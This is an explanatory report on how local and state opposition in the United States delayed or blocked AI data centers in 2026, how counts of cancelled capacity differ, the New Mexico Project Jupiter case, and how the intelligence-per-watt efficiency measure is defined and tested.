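Most local fights begin with zoning, which divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Where the zoning code lists data centers as a permitted use, a developer can build by right, which means officials must approve any plan that meets the written standards, without a council vote. Where the code doesn't allow them, the developer has to ask for the land to be rezoned, and the council can refuse. Refusal usually ends the project on that site, though the developer can redesign it, sue or look elsewhere.

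Communities can end building by right by changing their zoning codes so that each data center needs its own hearing and vote. This gives opponents a chance to stop a project or to bargain over noise, water and distance from homes. Parts of Adams County, Ohio, had no zoning rules until voters in two places approved them in November. Developers there will now need land with suitable zoning.

A moratorium stops officials from accepting applications or issuing permits while they write new rules. It delays new projects but usually doesn't affect those that already have full approval. A permanent ban prevents developers from building data centers anywhere in the town or county. Many bans apply only above 25 MW of peak demand, so they allow an ordinary server building but exclude AI campuses such as the one in Abilene, whose 1.2 GW is 48 times that limit.

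Opponents can also challenge the air or water permits for equipment a site depends on, first before the agency that issues them and then in court. If they win, the agency may have to repeat its review, or the plant may have to stop running. They can also sue over a missing permit, as in the Mississippi case about SpaceXAI's turbines.

Power lines, pipelines and water mains need a right of way across other people's land. A landowner or local government that refuses one can delay a data center even if the host town wants the project. Utilities can often take the land and pay compensation, so refusal is more likely to delay a power line than to stop it. Private pipelines are more vulnerable to refusal, at least in Texas.

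### What the states did in 2026

New York, Maine and Texas took the broadest action, and each chose a different point in the approval process.

| Action | Size covered | What it would halt | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order, July 14 | 50 MW or more | Discretionary state environmental permits | A state study is complete, in about a year |
| New York bill, passed in June | More than 20 MW | New data center permits | One year after it takes effect |
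| Maine bill, vetoed on April 24 | 20 MW or more | State and local permits | November 1, 2027 |
| Texas directive, August 3 | Every data center seeking a grid connection | New connections | An audit is complete, with no date set |

Hochul's order is the first statewide moratorium in the country, but its scope is limited. Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) explains that it doesn't affect applications the state had judged complete by July 14. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. Projects that need only local approval can go ahead. But a large campus that burns gas on site would probably need a state air permit, so the order makes it harder to bypass the grid with on-site power.

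The pause lasts until the state publishes its formal findings and a final study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, according to DLA Piper (2026). Hochul expects this to take about a year, and Quartz reports a one-year limit, but Foley found no fixed deadline in the order. In May 2026, New York had nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting for a grid connection, including more than 8 GW that arrived in 2025.

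New York's legislature had already passed the stricter 20 MW bill. It also contains labor protections and new rate classes for electricity and water, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul's office called the bill complicated, and she hadn't signed it when Foley wrote in August. A developer who shrinks a project to 49 MW to avoid the order could still fall under the bill if it becomes law.

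Maine Governor Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers but said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the town of Jay. Legislators lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override her (Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). She did sign a separate law that denies data centers a state business incentive (Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*). Berry predicted that Mainers would now act "community by community", and in November four Maine towns voted for limits on data centers.

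Texas had welcomed data centers until Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican running for reelection, ordered an audit of them. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts requests to join the main Texas grid at about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand. Each data center project must disclose its owners, public subsidies, electricity and water use, plans for on-site power and measures to protect its neighbors. Regulators must refuse to connect any project that doesn't comply.

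Data centers that are already running can keep operating during the pause (Linklaters, *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*). The grid operator postponed the notices it had planned to send to large users on August 7 (Troutman, 2026). The audit covers only projects that want a grid connection, so it doesn't apply to a campus that generates all its own power. The pause therefore gives developers another reason to build gas plants on site, which could strengthen local objections to air pollution.

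Other governors have not gone as far. *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026) reports that Maryland Governor Wes Moore proposed regulations in September but not a pause.

### Ballot measures

Voters decided 47 local measures on data centers in 2026 up to November 4, and 46 of the results favored tighter control. Six of the votes came earlier in the year. The other 41 took place on November 3, and Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted the results:

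| Type of measure on November 3 | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Passed |
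| Rezoning or a new permitted use for specific land | 5 | Failed |
| Terms for talks with a data center company | 1 | Failed |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Failed |
| Extra review of certain developments | 1 | Failed |

The extra review was in Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where the vote favored the developers. Nine of the other 40 measures were advisory, so they put pressure on officials without binding them. Seventeen were full or partial bans. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused to rezone four areas from residential to industrial use, which blocked data centers there without a general ban.

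Rules that require voter approval add an election to a project's schedule, and lenders can't be sure of the result. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 MW or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on any project over $450 million at a former General Motors plant. The city had been considering an $8 billion, 800 MW campus there, according to Ballotpedia (2026). In Port Washington, Wisconsin, which hosts a 1.3 GW Stargate site, voters passed a measure that requires their approval for tax incentives (MultiState).

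The near-unanimous results overstate how uniform national opinion is, because most of these votes happened where opponents had already organized. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports a September count in which citizens' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. Organizing is harder across a whole state. In Ohio, backers of a proposed amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW statewide failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1, and they now hope for a vote in November 2027.

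Courts can also keep a question off the ballot. In Frederick County, Maryland, a judge ruled that voters couldn't overturn a data center zone because the county's charter doesn't allow referendums on ordinances, according to Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*.

### Local pauses and the Memphis vote

By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centers, as Aton found in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Aton argues that local action is harder for the largest companies to handle than a few statewide laws, because opponents have more influence locally and companies have to lobby hundreds of governments and follow different rules in each. In California, officials passed or proposed at least 26 bans, moratoriums or resolutions between June and late October, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on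 data centers* (2026).

Many of these governments acted before anyone applied to build. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause on June 30 while it wrote rules on land use and the environment. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause after developers approached neighboring towns. Pauses like these may not stop any existing project, but they leave developers fewer places to consider for the next one.

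Memphis had more experience because it already hosts SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites. The city's draft law says that large data centers can place unusual demands on the electricity supply and may need cooling equipment, a lot of water, and many backup generators, substations and batteries. It also lists possible effects on wastewater, emergency services, traffic, lighting, vibration, noise and air quality.

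An 18-month moratorium failed in the Memphis council on a 6-6 vote. On October 20 the council passed a 135-day pause by 7-5, as Greenwood reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). It had also considered a one-year version, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026). If the pause began with the vote, it ends on about March 4, 2027, while an 18-month pause would have lasted until April 2028.

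Even the short, 135-day pause is longer than the 122 days xAI needed to bring its first Memphis data center online. But most developers now wait much longer than 135 days for engines, turbines or a grid connection, so the pause might not delay them. An 18-month pause would have been much harder to absorb. The permanent rules matter more than the length of the pause, because they will determine whether large data centers can still be built in the city afterward. The council discussed possible zoning standards on November 9 but didn't vote on any.

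### Lawsuits, overrides and offers to pay

Developers have challenged some moratoriums in federal court as unconstitutional. In early August, DC Blox sued Nashville over a moratorium that stopped it from building next to the city zoo. According to Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026), DC Blox argues that Nashville denied it due process, which requires governments to treat property rights fairly, and equal protection, which forbids them to single someone out without good reason. Another developer has sued Wixom, Michigan, over its moratorium, and Thor Equities has sued Urbana, Ohio, for rejecting its project.

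Vorys, Thor Equities' law firm, had advised in April that such claims are stronger when a government singles out data centers without a sound factual basis. A list of specific harms, like the one in Memphis's draft law, can therefore help a city defend itself. A developer may also struggle to prove that it had a property right to lose. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one challenge partly because the developer described its property interest inconsistently, though the developer can file again.

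Narrower objections to moratoriums have done better. In Imperial County, California, a court found too little evidence of the immediate threat that an emergency moratorium requires (Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). In Chatham County, North Carolina, a state judge exempted a 750 MW cryptocurrency mining project from a one-year moratorium. The developer had spent $11 million on its plans, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which allowed a $5 billion project to move toward a vote (Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

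Developers can sometimes end a data center moratorium by suing, without having to win in court. Hill County, Texas, adopted the state's first countywide moratorium in May and dropped it after the developer of an $80 million project sued. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that these suits are fairly cheap to bring and costly for local governments to defend. Small counties may therefore drop a moratorium that a large city would defend.

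State legislatures could override local rules, because cities and counties get their zoning powers from the state. Some states have done this to get more housing built, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to do so for something as unpopular as data centers. November's results support that view, since a legislator who voted to override a local ban would be opposing most of the people who voted on it.

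The federal government has less direct control over land use. The White House's 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, aims to speed up federal permits, which doesn't help a developer blocked by a zoning board. President Trump condemned New York's moratorium and said Hochul had acted for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). A week after the election, *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026) argued that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums. Using them would almost certainly lead to a court case, and developers would have to wait for the outcome.

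Companies can also offer to pay for the power they need, as the developer of Stargate's site in Milam County, Texas, plans to do. This promise protects households if the power plants are ready when the data center opens and the company also pays for new lines. It does nothing about noise, water or lost farmland, so it is unlikely to satisfy every opponent.

### Since the November elections

Cities have continued to add restrictions since the vote. On November 6, Boise's mayor proposed a moratorium on what she called "mega data centers," though the city had no applications for one. The city council approved the moratorium four days later, with immediate effect. On November 9, Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5-0 to extend its pause until June 30, 2027. The same evening, the council in Marshalltown, Iowa, debated permanent zoning rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to its planning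 commission.

As of November 18, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, still opposed a pause, even as the idea gained support, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*. Three more local votes are scheduled for December. Clarksville, Arkansas, will decide whether to authorize bonds for two data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban.

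## How much computing capacity local opposition has delayed or stopped

By early October 2026, developers had canceled at least $260 billion of US data-center projects that year after sustained local opposition, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). SemiAnalysis doubts that such losses matter much yet. In June, its *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reported that the firm had changed one of its main forecasts by only about 1% in six months. That forecast covers the data-center capacity that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026. The article argues that nearly all the lost projects were speculative, with no equipment on order and no grid-connection agreement.

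Both figures could be right, because cancelling a project that would have opened in 2029 adds its full value to the total for cancelled projects but doesn't change a forecast for 2026.

### What the counts include

The most widely quoted count comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Miquel Vila, who studies supply chains and political risk, maintains it. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* adds up the publicly disclosed value of projects "blocked or delayed amid coordinated local opposition, moratoria, and litigation". Because "amid" does not mean "because of", the total may include projects that had other problems too.

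In the second quarter of 2026, the latest with public figures, local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That was down from at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. The free summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and the project-level data is for sale. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion as blocked and $46 billion as delayed, so only 28% of the total had been stopped.

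Two other counts leave out delays. Heatmap Pro, the research service of Heatmap News, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media for cancellations. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*), counts projects that stopped because of community opposition. Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026: local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

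| Count | Period | Projects | Stated value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | Third quarter of 2026 | Not given | $130 billion | Canceled |
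| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

Heatmap Pro found twice as much canceled investment as Relae did for the same three months, so the total depends heavily on which projects are counted. Heatmap News thinks even its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment and the total leaves out some projects stalled by state moratoriums.

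### Converting dollars into gigawatts

A lab cares about lost capacity, which dollar totals measure badly. Two of OpenAI's Stargate sites show why. The one in Saline Township, Michigan, has a stated cost of $16 billion for 1.4 GW. The one in New Mexico has a stated value of up to $165 billion for 2.45 GW:

Michigan: $16 billion ÷ 1.4 GW ≈ $11.4 billion per GW

New Mexico: $165 billion ÷ 2.45 GW ≈ $67 billion per GW

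Costs per gigawatt probably differ because some developers include the chips and others count only land, buildings and electrical equipment. At the New Mexico rate, $260 billion of canceled projects comes to about 3.9 GW, compared with about 23 GW at the Michigan rate. The higher estimate exceeds the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2026.

Heatmap Pro counted 25 data center cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024, with a combined demand of at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The projects averaged roughly 190 MW each, less than a sixth of the Abilene campus, so most of those that opponents stopped in 2025 were probably not meant for training frontier models.

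### The claim that half of 2026 capacity was lost

A much larger estimate spread through the press in the spring of 2026. In February, the data company Sightline Climate had said that as many as half of the data centers due to open worldwide that year could face delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) explains that the estimate was based on up to 11 GW that developers had announced for the year without any sign of construction, when a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

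On April 1, Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States. About 12 GW was due in 2026, and about 5 GW of it was under construction:

(12 − 5) ÷ 12 ≈ 58%

Bloomberg's article was about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Its estimate covered possible delays from several causes and did not measure local opposition. Within days, other outlets had turned that estimate into a claim that half of US data centers had been canceled.

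Knuhtsen and colleagues object first to the denominator. In their satellite images, the two largest hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction, before counting any outside developers. They conclude that Sightline mostly tracks big, well-publicized projects, which are the likeliest to slip. The effect on the percentage can be large. If all 7 GW of Sightline's unstarted projects failed while 21 GW of other capacity opened on time, the loss would be

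7 ÷ (7 + 21) = 25%

This is only an illustration, since the two firms may define capacity differently. Knuhtsen and colleagues also don't say how much of the construction in their images is due in 2026, and a large campus can take years to build. The images are good evidence that Sightline's list is incomplete, but they don't show that projects due in 2026 are on time.

Their other objection is that the missing 7 GW was never going to open in 2026. A data center can take more than four years to go from land purchase to operation. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Another developer, Cloudburst, is making progress in San Marcos, Texas, but it had promised only 50 MW by late 2026. Some public estimates listed its full 1.2 GW for that year.

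SemiAnalysis treats a project as serious once it has at least two of land control, a definite source of power, and permits. It assigns most others to 2028 or later. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) supports this part of the argument, finding that cancellations usually come while developers are still acquiring land or seeking zoning approval, and that nobody had invested in physical infrastructure in the cases it described. In one case, the developer Cloverleaf dropped its plan for Greenleaf, Wisconsin, in January after residents and officials opposed it.

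### Speculative requests in Texas

Texas has the biggest known gap between requests and real projects. In April 2026 the main grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the grid's record peak of about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for over 87% of the total, and Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW as "phantom" demand:

data centers: 410 × 0.87 ≈ 357 GW

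after removing phantom demand: 357 − 311 = 46 GW

By this estimate, seven-eighths of the power requested in the queue could be withdrawn without any loss of computing. The remaining 46 GW is still more than half of the state's record peak demand, so the grid would be under pressure even without the speculative requests.

Texas's Senate Bill 6 now requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept power cuts in an emergency. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings have slowed as a result. They haven't stopped, since the governor's office counted about 474 GW of filings in August. The minimum fee is only $100 per megawatt for a 1 GW campus.

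### What a steady forecast can tell

SemiAnalysis had already left the weakest projects out of its 2026 forecast, so their cancellation couldn't lower the forecast. A site due to open by December 2026 would also have needed most of its approvals before this year's surge in opposition. The 1% revision is therefore good evidence that opposition has removed little capacity so far, but it is of almost no use for predicting the effect in 2028.

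The revision for colocation, in which a developer builds a data center and leases it to others, was larger but still under 5%. That figure matters more to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their capacity. Many of the delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues trace were not caused by local opposition. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised the first 50 MW in four months but took ten or eleven because suppliers were late and the equipment took longer than expected to install.

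SemiAnalysis sells the forecast it is defending, but other trackers also report continued growth. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that construction starts are rising fast despite the delays and moratoriums. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, describes similar findings from three more research groups in August.

### The New Mexico Stargate campus

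Opposition has had more effect on Project Jupiter, the campus that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The account of events up to June comes from Knuhtsen and colleagues, who worked from permit filings.

In November 2025 the developer applied for air permits for two gas-turbine plants on the campus. It asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review. State regulators replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. If the two were counted as a single plant, even the limits the developer requested would have added up to almost twice the threshold. The developer also hadn't secured the turbines, and wrote in one application that its choice of model would depend on what was available to buy.

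The gas was supposed to arrive by August 15, 2026 through a new pipeline. On March 20, the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. Three days later, the air regulators postponed their decision from April 22 to July 21 and ordered a public hearing. They cited about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plans to change its application.

Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on April 27 and switched to fuel cells, which it expected to emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It announced the new design in early June (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*). But fuel cells also need gas, and in April staff at FERC, the federal energy regulator, had protested that the pipeline lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. Environmental groups had also intervened in the case. The developers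 did not fix the problem within the 30 days allowed, so FERC began a full review and asked for routes that avoid state land. The pipeline company replied that no workable one existed.

On June 10, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, Knuhtsen and colleagues published an estimate that put first power in 2029.

New Mexico's land commissioner refused Project Jupiter's pipeline again in July, citing environmental concerns and the little revenue it would bring the state (D’Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). In August the state Supreme Court halted work on the project's air permit (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). On September 17 the justices unanimously let the work resume and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts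 stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that new modeling had doubled some pollution estimates for the fuel-cell design. A day later, Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* announced another redesign, which the company attributed to regulators' questions and public comments. In November the developer gave up its right to a permit decision by November 23 and asked to postpone a hearing set for December 7, according to Willis's *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* (2026). Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) noted that the buildings already standing on the campus still had no power.

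Oracle may be able to get some gas sooner by truck. It has supplied a Salt Lake City data center that way for more than a year, according to Gentin's *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (2026). *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that trucked gas costs about four times as much as piped gas and that the pipeline's new target date is February 1, 2027. Trucks might bring the first buildings online before 2029, but replacing the whole pipeline would require hauling 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. Oracle's own date looks unlikely, because as of October the company hadn't started building the power plant.

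### What the opponents caused and what the design caused

| Setback | Contribution of the design | Contribution of opponents and officials |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine permits | Limits set just under the federal threshold, and no turbines secured | About 7,155 comments and a public hearing |
| Pipeline route | One new line for the whole campus, with no workable alternative | Two refusals by the state land commissioner's office |
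| Federal pipeline approval | No historic preservation clearance | Protest by FERC staff, and environmental groups in the case |
| Fuel-cell permit | Higher pollution estimates and another redesign | Strong public interest and a 25-day court stay |

Opponents helped delay the air permits by 115 days. The first postponement lasted 90 days, partly because the developer's plans changed, and a court stay added 25. Oracle's and SemiAnalysis's dates are at least 18 months apart, mostly because of the pipeline.

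The pipeline refusals are harder to classify. The land commissioner, an elected official, raised environmental objections, so she was acting partly on the same concerns as the protesters. But her refusal could hold up a 2.45 GW campus only because the developers had started building before they had a route for the gas. A site with a second pipeline or a grid connection would probably have been delayed by months instead of years. Knuhtsen and colleagues similarly conclude that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project this large but can delay it past its deadlines.

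### What a count of blocked projects misses

In March 2026, regulators postponed permits for Project Jupiter, a campus with a stated value of up to $165 billion. That figure is larger than any of Data Center Watch's quarterly totals and its total for 2025, so none of those totals can include the campus at full value. Such counts can evidently leave out, or greatly understate, the kind of delay that matters most to a frontier lab.

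Counts of canceled projects can also overstate the capacity lost, because developers may build elsewhere. A developer that expects to lose a vote often withdraws first, so that opponents in other places can't point to a public victory. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that it then moves to a friendlier place, files a new design or picks a former industrial site, and that the biggest companies hold land in several places for this purpose. Suppose ten projects of 500 MW each are canceled, and seven are then built elsewhere in the country. A count would record 5 GW of cancellations, even if only 1.5 GW was lost and the other 3.5 GW was delayed by a year.

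A refusal may not stop a project even at its original site. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of the data center in Saline began weeks after residents voted against it.

The records omit the many sites that hyperscalers drop before the public hears of them, and the projects that developers never propose because they expect local opposition. In August, according to Data Center Watch, the city council of Jefferson, Texas, passed a resolution against data centers. If such measures deter developers, fewer projects will be proposed there, and fewer will be blocked. The drop from 75 projects to 45 between the first and second quarters could therefore mean that opposition had weakened, or that developers were avoiding places where they expected it.

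Opposition also raises costs. At the equipment prices SemiAnalysis gave in late 2025, fuel cells cost $1,000 to $2,300 more per kilowatt than the kind of turbine Oracle first chose. For 2.45 GW, the difference is $2.5 to $5.6 billion, or up to about 3% of the campus's stated value. Concessions to neighbors can be much cheaper. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leased it back to the city for $10 a year.

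### Whether events since June weaken the reply

In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed the effect of moratoriums because they covered places with little data center development. Maine, whose legislature had passed a statewide pause, had less than 5 MW of capacity planned. The four Indiana counties they list had no data centers and only early-stage proposals.

New York, which paused some state permits in July, had nearly 12 GW of data-center requests waiting for a grid connection. If about 13% of those requests are for real projects, as in Texas, the pause could affect roughly 1.5 GW, slightly more than the Abilene campus's capacity. Texas is a far bigger market, and its August pause on new grid connections would delay serious projects if it lasted into 2028. Local votes in November added 17 full or partial bans.

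Local opposition is unlikely to change the 2026 forecast much, since the buildings due this year were well advanced by the summer. It matters more for the end of the decade, when SemiAnalysis's figures leave less room for losses than its reply suggests. In June, the firm counted more than 1,000 GW of requests from large users across the country. If the same share of these were real as in Texas, that would be about 130 GW. The firm also expects the country to add 84 GW in 2030 alone, after several years of rapid growth. Unless campuses outside the queue make up the difference, many projects that look speculative today will have to be built to meet the forecast, so opponents who stop them would be removing capacity it depends on.

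### Data that would settle the dispute

A public list of projects would help most. It would give each project's capacity in megawatts, its stage when opposition began, the official reason for any delay, and what the developer did next. Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis each sell some of this information, so outsiders can't easily check whether the projects Data Center Watch lists as canceled were in SemiAnalysis's forecast.

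With such a list, researchers could take every project that had secured land, power or permits by a certain date and follow it for several years. They would compare contested projects with uncontested ones of similar size and the same power source, because opponents tend to target large sites that burn gas. If projects in both groups opened equally often and equally late, SemiAnalysis would be right that opposition mostly removes projects that were never going to be built.

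SemiAnalysis's revisions to its 2028 and 2029 forecasts would give an earlier sign. Cuts made because developers can't find replacement sites would mean that local opposition has begun to limit total capacity. If the forecasts hold and developers move the canceled projects to other counties, opposition will mainly have changed where the labs build.

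## How intelligence per watt is defined and measured

A lab that can't get more power because of the grid, a late turbine or a county vote can still try to do more with the power it has. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that the number of computations a computer could do with one kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. In November 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the AI cloud company Together AI proposed a similar measure for AI models, intelligence per watt (IPW), which uses the accuracy of a model's answers instead of the number of computations.

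### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Koomey and colleagues combined historical data on computer speed with the measured power draw of each machine at full load:

computations per kWh = computations in an hour at full load ÷ kWh used in that hour

Their series starts with ENIAC, a room-sized computer built from vacuum tubes. The 63 years to 2009 allow for about 40 doublings, so a kilowatt-hour powered roughly a trillion times as much computing at the end as at the start. Most of the gain came from making tubes, and later transistors, smaller. Smaller parts switch faster and use less power, so engineers who wanted speed also got efficiency. Around 1960, when transistors were replacing tubes, the most efficient computers did about 100 times as much per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient.

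The pace had already slowed by the time the study came out. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reanalyzed the same data and found that after 2000, efficiency at full load doubled only every 2.6 years. At that rate, efficiency increases 14-fold in ten years, compared with 83-fold at the old rate. He links the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which transistors needed proportionally less power as they shrank.

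In a blog post also called *Intelligence Per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and their Stanford colleagues point out that personal computers took over much of the work of mainframes without having to outperform them, once they were efficient enough to do what people needed with the power available on a desk. The team designed IPW to find out whether laptops could take over some of the work of AI data centers in the same way, not to compare labs.

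### The two formulas

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence Per Watt*, define the measure for one model running on one chip:

accuracy per watt = E[acc(m, q)] ÷ E[P(m, h, q)]

accuracy per joule = E[acc(m, q)] ÷ E[P(m, h, q) × τ(m, h, q)]

- m is the model, h is the chip and q is a single query.
- E[ ] means the average over all the queries in the test.
- acc is the accuracy of the answer, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
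- P is the average power, in watts, while the chip works on the query.
- τ (tau) is the time in seconds to process the query and write the whole answer.

A joule is one watt for one second, so P × τ is the query's energy use in joules. IPW is usually measured as accuracy per watt, and intelligence per joule (IPJ) as accuracy per joule. The team also defines versions based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but the main results use accuracy.

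IPJ is the number of correct answers per joule. If a chip uses 10 million joules on 1,000 queries and gets 700 right, its IPJ is 700 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.00007. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so that comes to 252 correct answers per kilowatt-hour, a close counterpart to Koomey's measure.

IPW is harder to interpret than computing speed per watt because it ignores how long an answer takes. Computing speed is measured in computations per second, and a watt is a joule per second, so dividing speed by watts cancels the seconds and gives computations per joule. IPW divides accuracy by watts, and accuracy is not a rate, so the seconds don't cancel. If two chips are equally accurate, but one draws half as much power and takes ten times as long, that chip scores twice as high on IPW even though it uses five times as much energy per answer.

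The team ran the small model Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro and on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer with Apple's M4 Max chip. The phone got 38.0% of the answers right, drew 9.5 watts and took 36.8 seconds per query. The Mac got 44.5% right, drew 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds.

phone, per watt: 0.380 ÷ 9.5 = 0.0400

Mac, per watt: 0.445 ÷ 240 = 0.00185

phone, per joule: 0.380 ÷ (9.5 × 36.8) = 0.00109

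Mac, per joule: 0.445 ÷ (240 × 3.5) = 0.00053

Counting time cuts the phone's lead from about 22 times to about 2. (The paper prints 0.0133 for the phone's IPW, a third of what its own accuracy and power figures give, and so reports a lead of about 7 times.)

Power is still worth measuring for a phone or laptop, because the battery and cooling limit how many watts the device can use at any moment. A model that needs more than that won't run well on the device, even if it would finish quickly.

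### What the team tested

The test set has just over a million queries from four datasets:

| Dataset | Queries | Content | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 500,000 | Real ChatGPT prompts | An AI judge rates the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | Reasoning questions, many in math and science | An AI judge finds that the answer agrees with a reference answer |
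| SuperGPQA | 26,500 | Graduate-level questions from 285 fields | The model picks the right option |
| MMLU Pro | 12,000 | Knowledge questions with ten options each | The model picks the right option |

Every query is single-turn, meaning the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. The team removed duplicates, unintelligible prompts, non-English chats and anything longer than 32,000 characters. The overall success rates weight each dataset equally, so a SuperGPQA question counts almost 19 times as much as a WildChat prompt.

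The team ran more than 20 local models, mainly from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families. It counted a model as local if it uses no more than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has far more than that in total but qualifies because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each word. The whole model still has to fit in memory, and the Mac Studio in the study had 128 GB.

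The main study covers eight chips by the paper's count, including the M4 Max, two Nvidia workstation cards, and data-center chips from Nvidia, AMD and SambaNova. Each chip answered one query at a time. That is normal on a laptop, but data centers usually process many requests together (batching), which lowers the energy used per request.

Software on each machine recorded the chip's power every 50 milliseconds. Where the chip had no energy counter of its own, the team added up the readings:

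energy per query ≈ sum of (each power reading × 0.05 seconds)

A ten-second answer produces 200 readings, or one every 50 milliseconds. Earlier studies took readings every 100 milliseconds or even every 15 seconds, so they could miss short peaks. The team ran each query ten times and averaged the results. The readings cover only the accelerator (on the Mac, the graphics part of the chip). They leave out the main processor, fans, losses in the power supply and, in a data center, the cooling.

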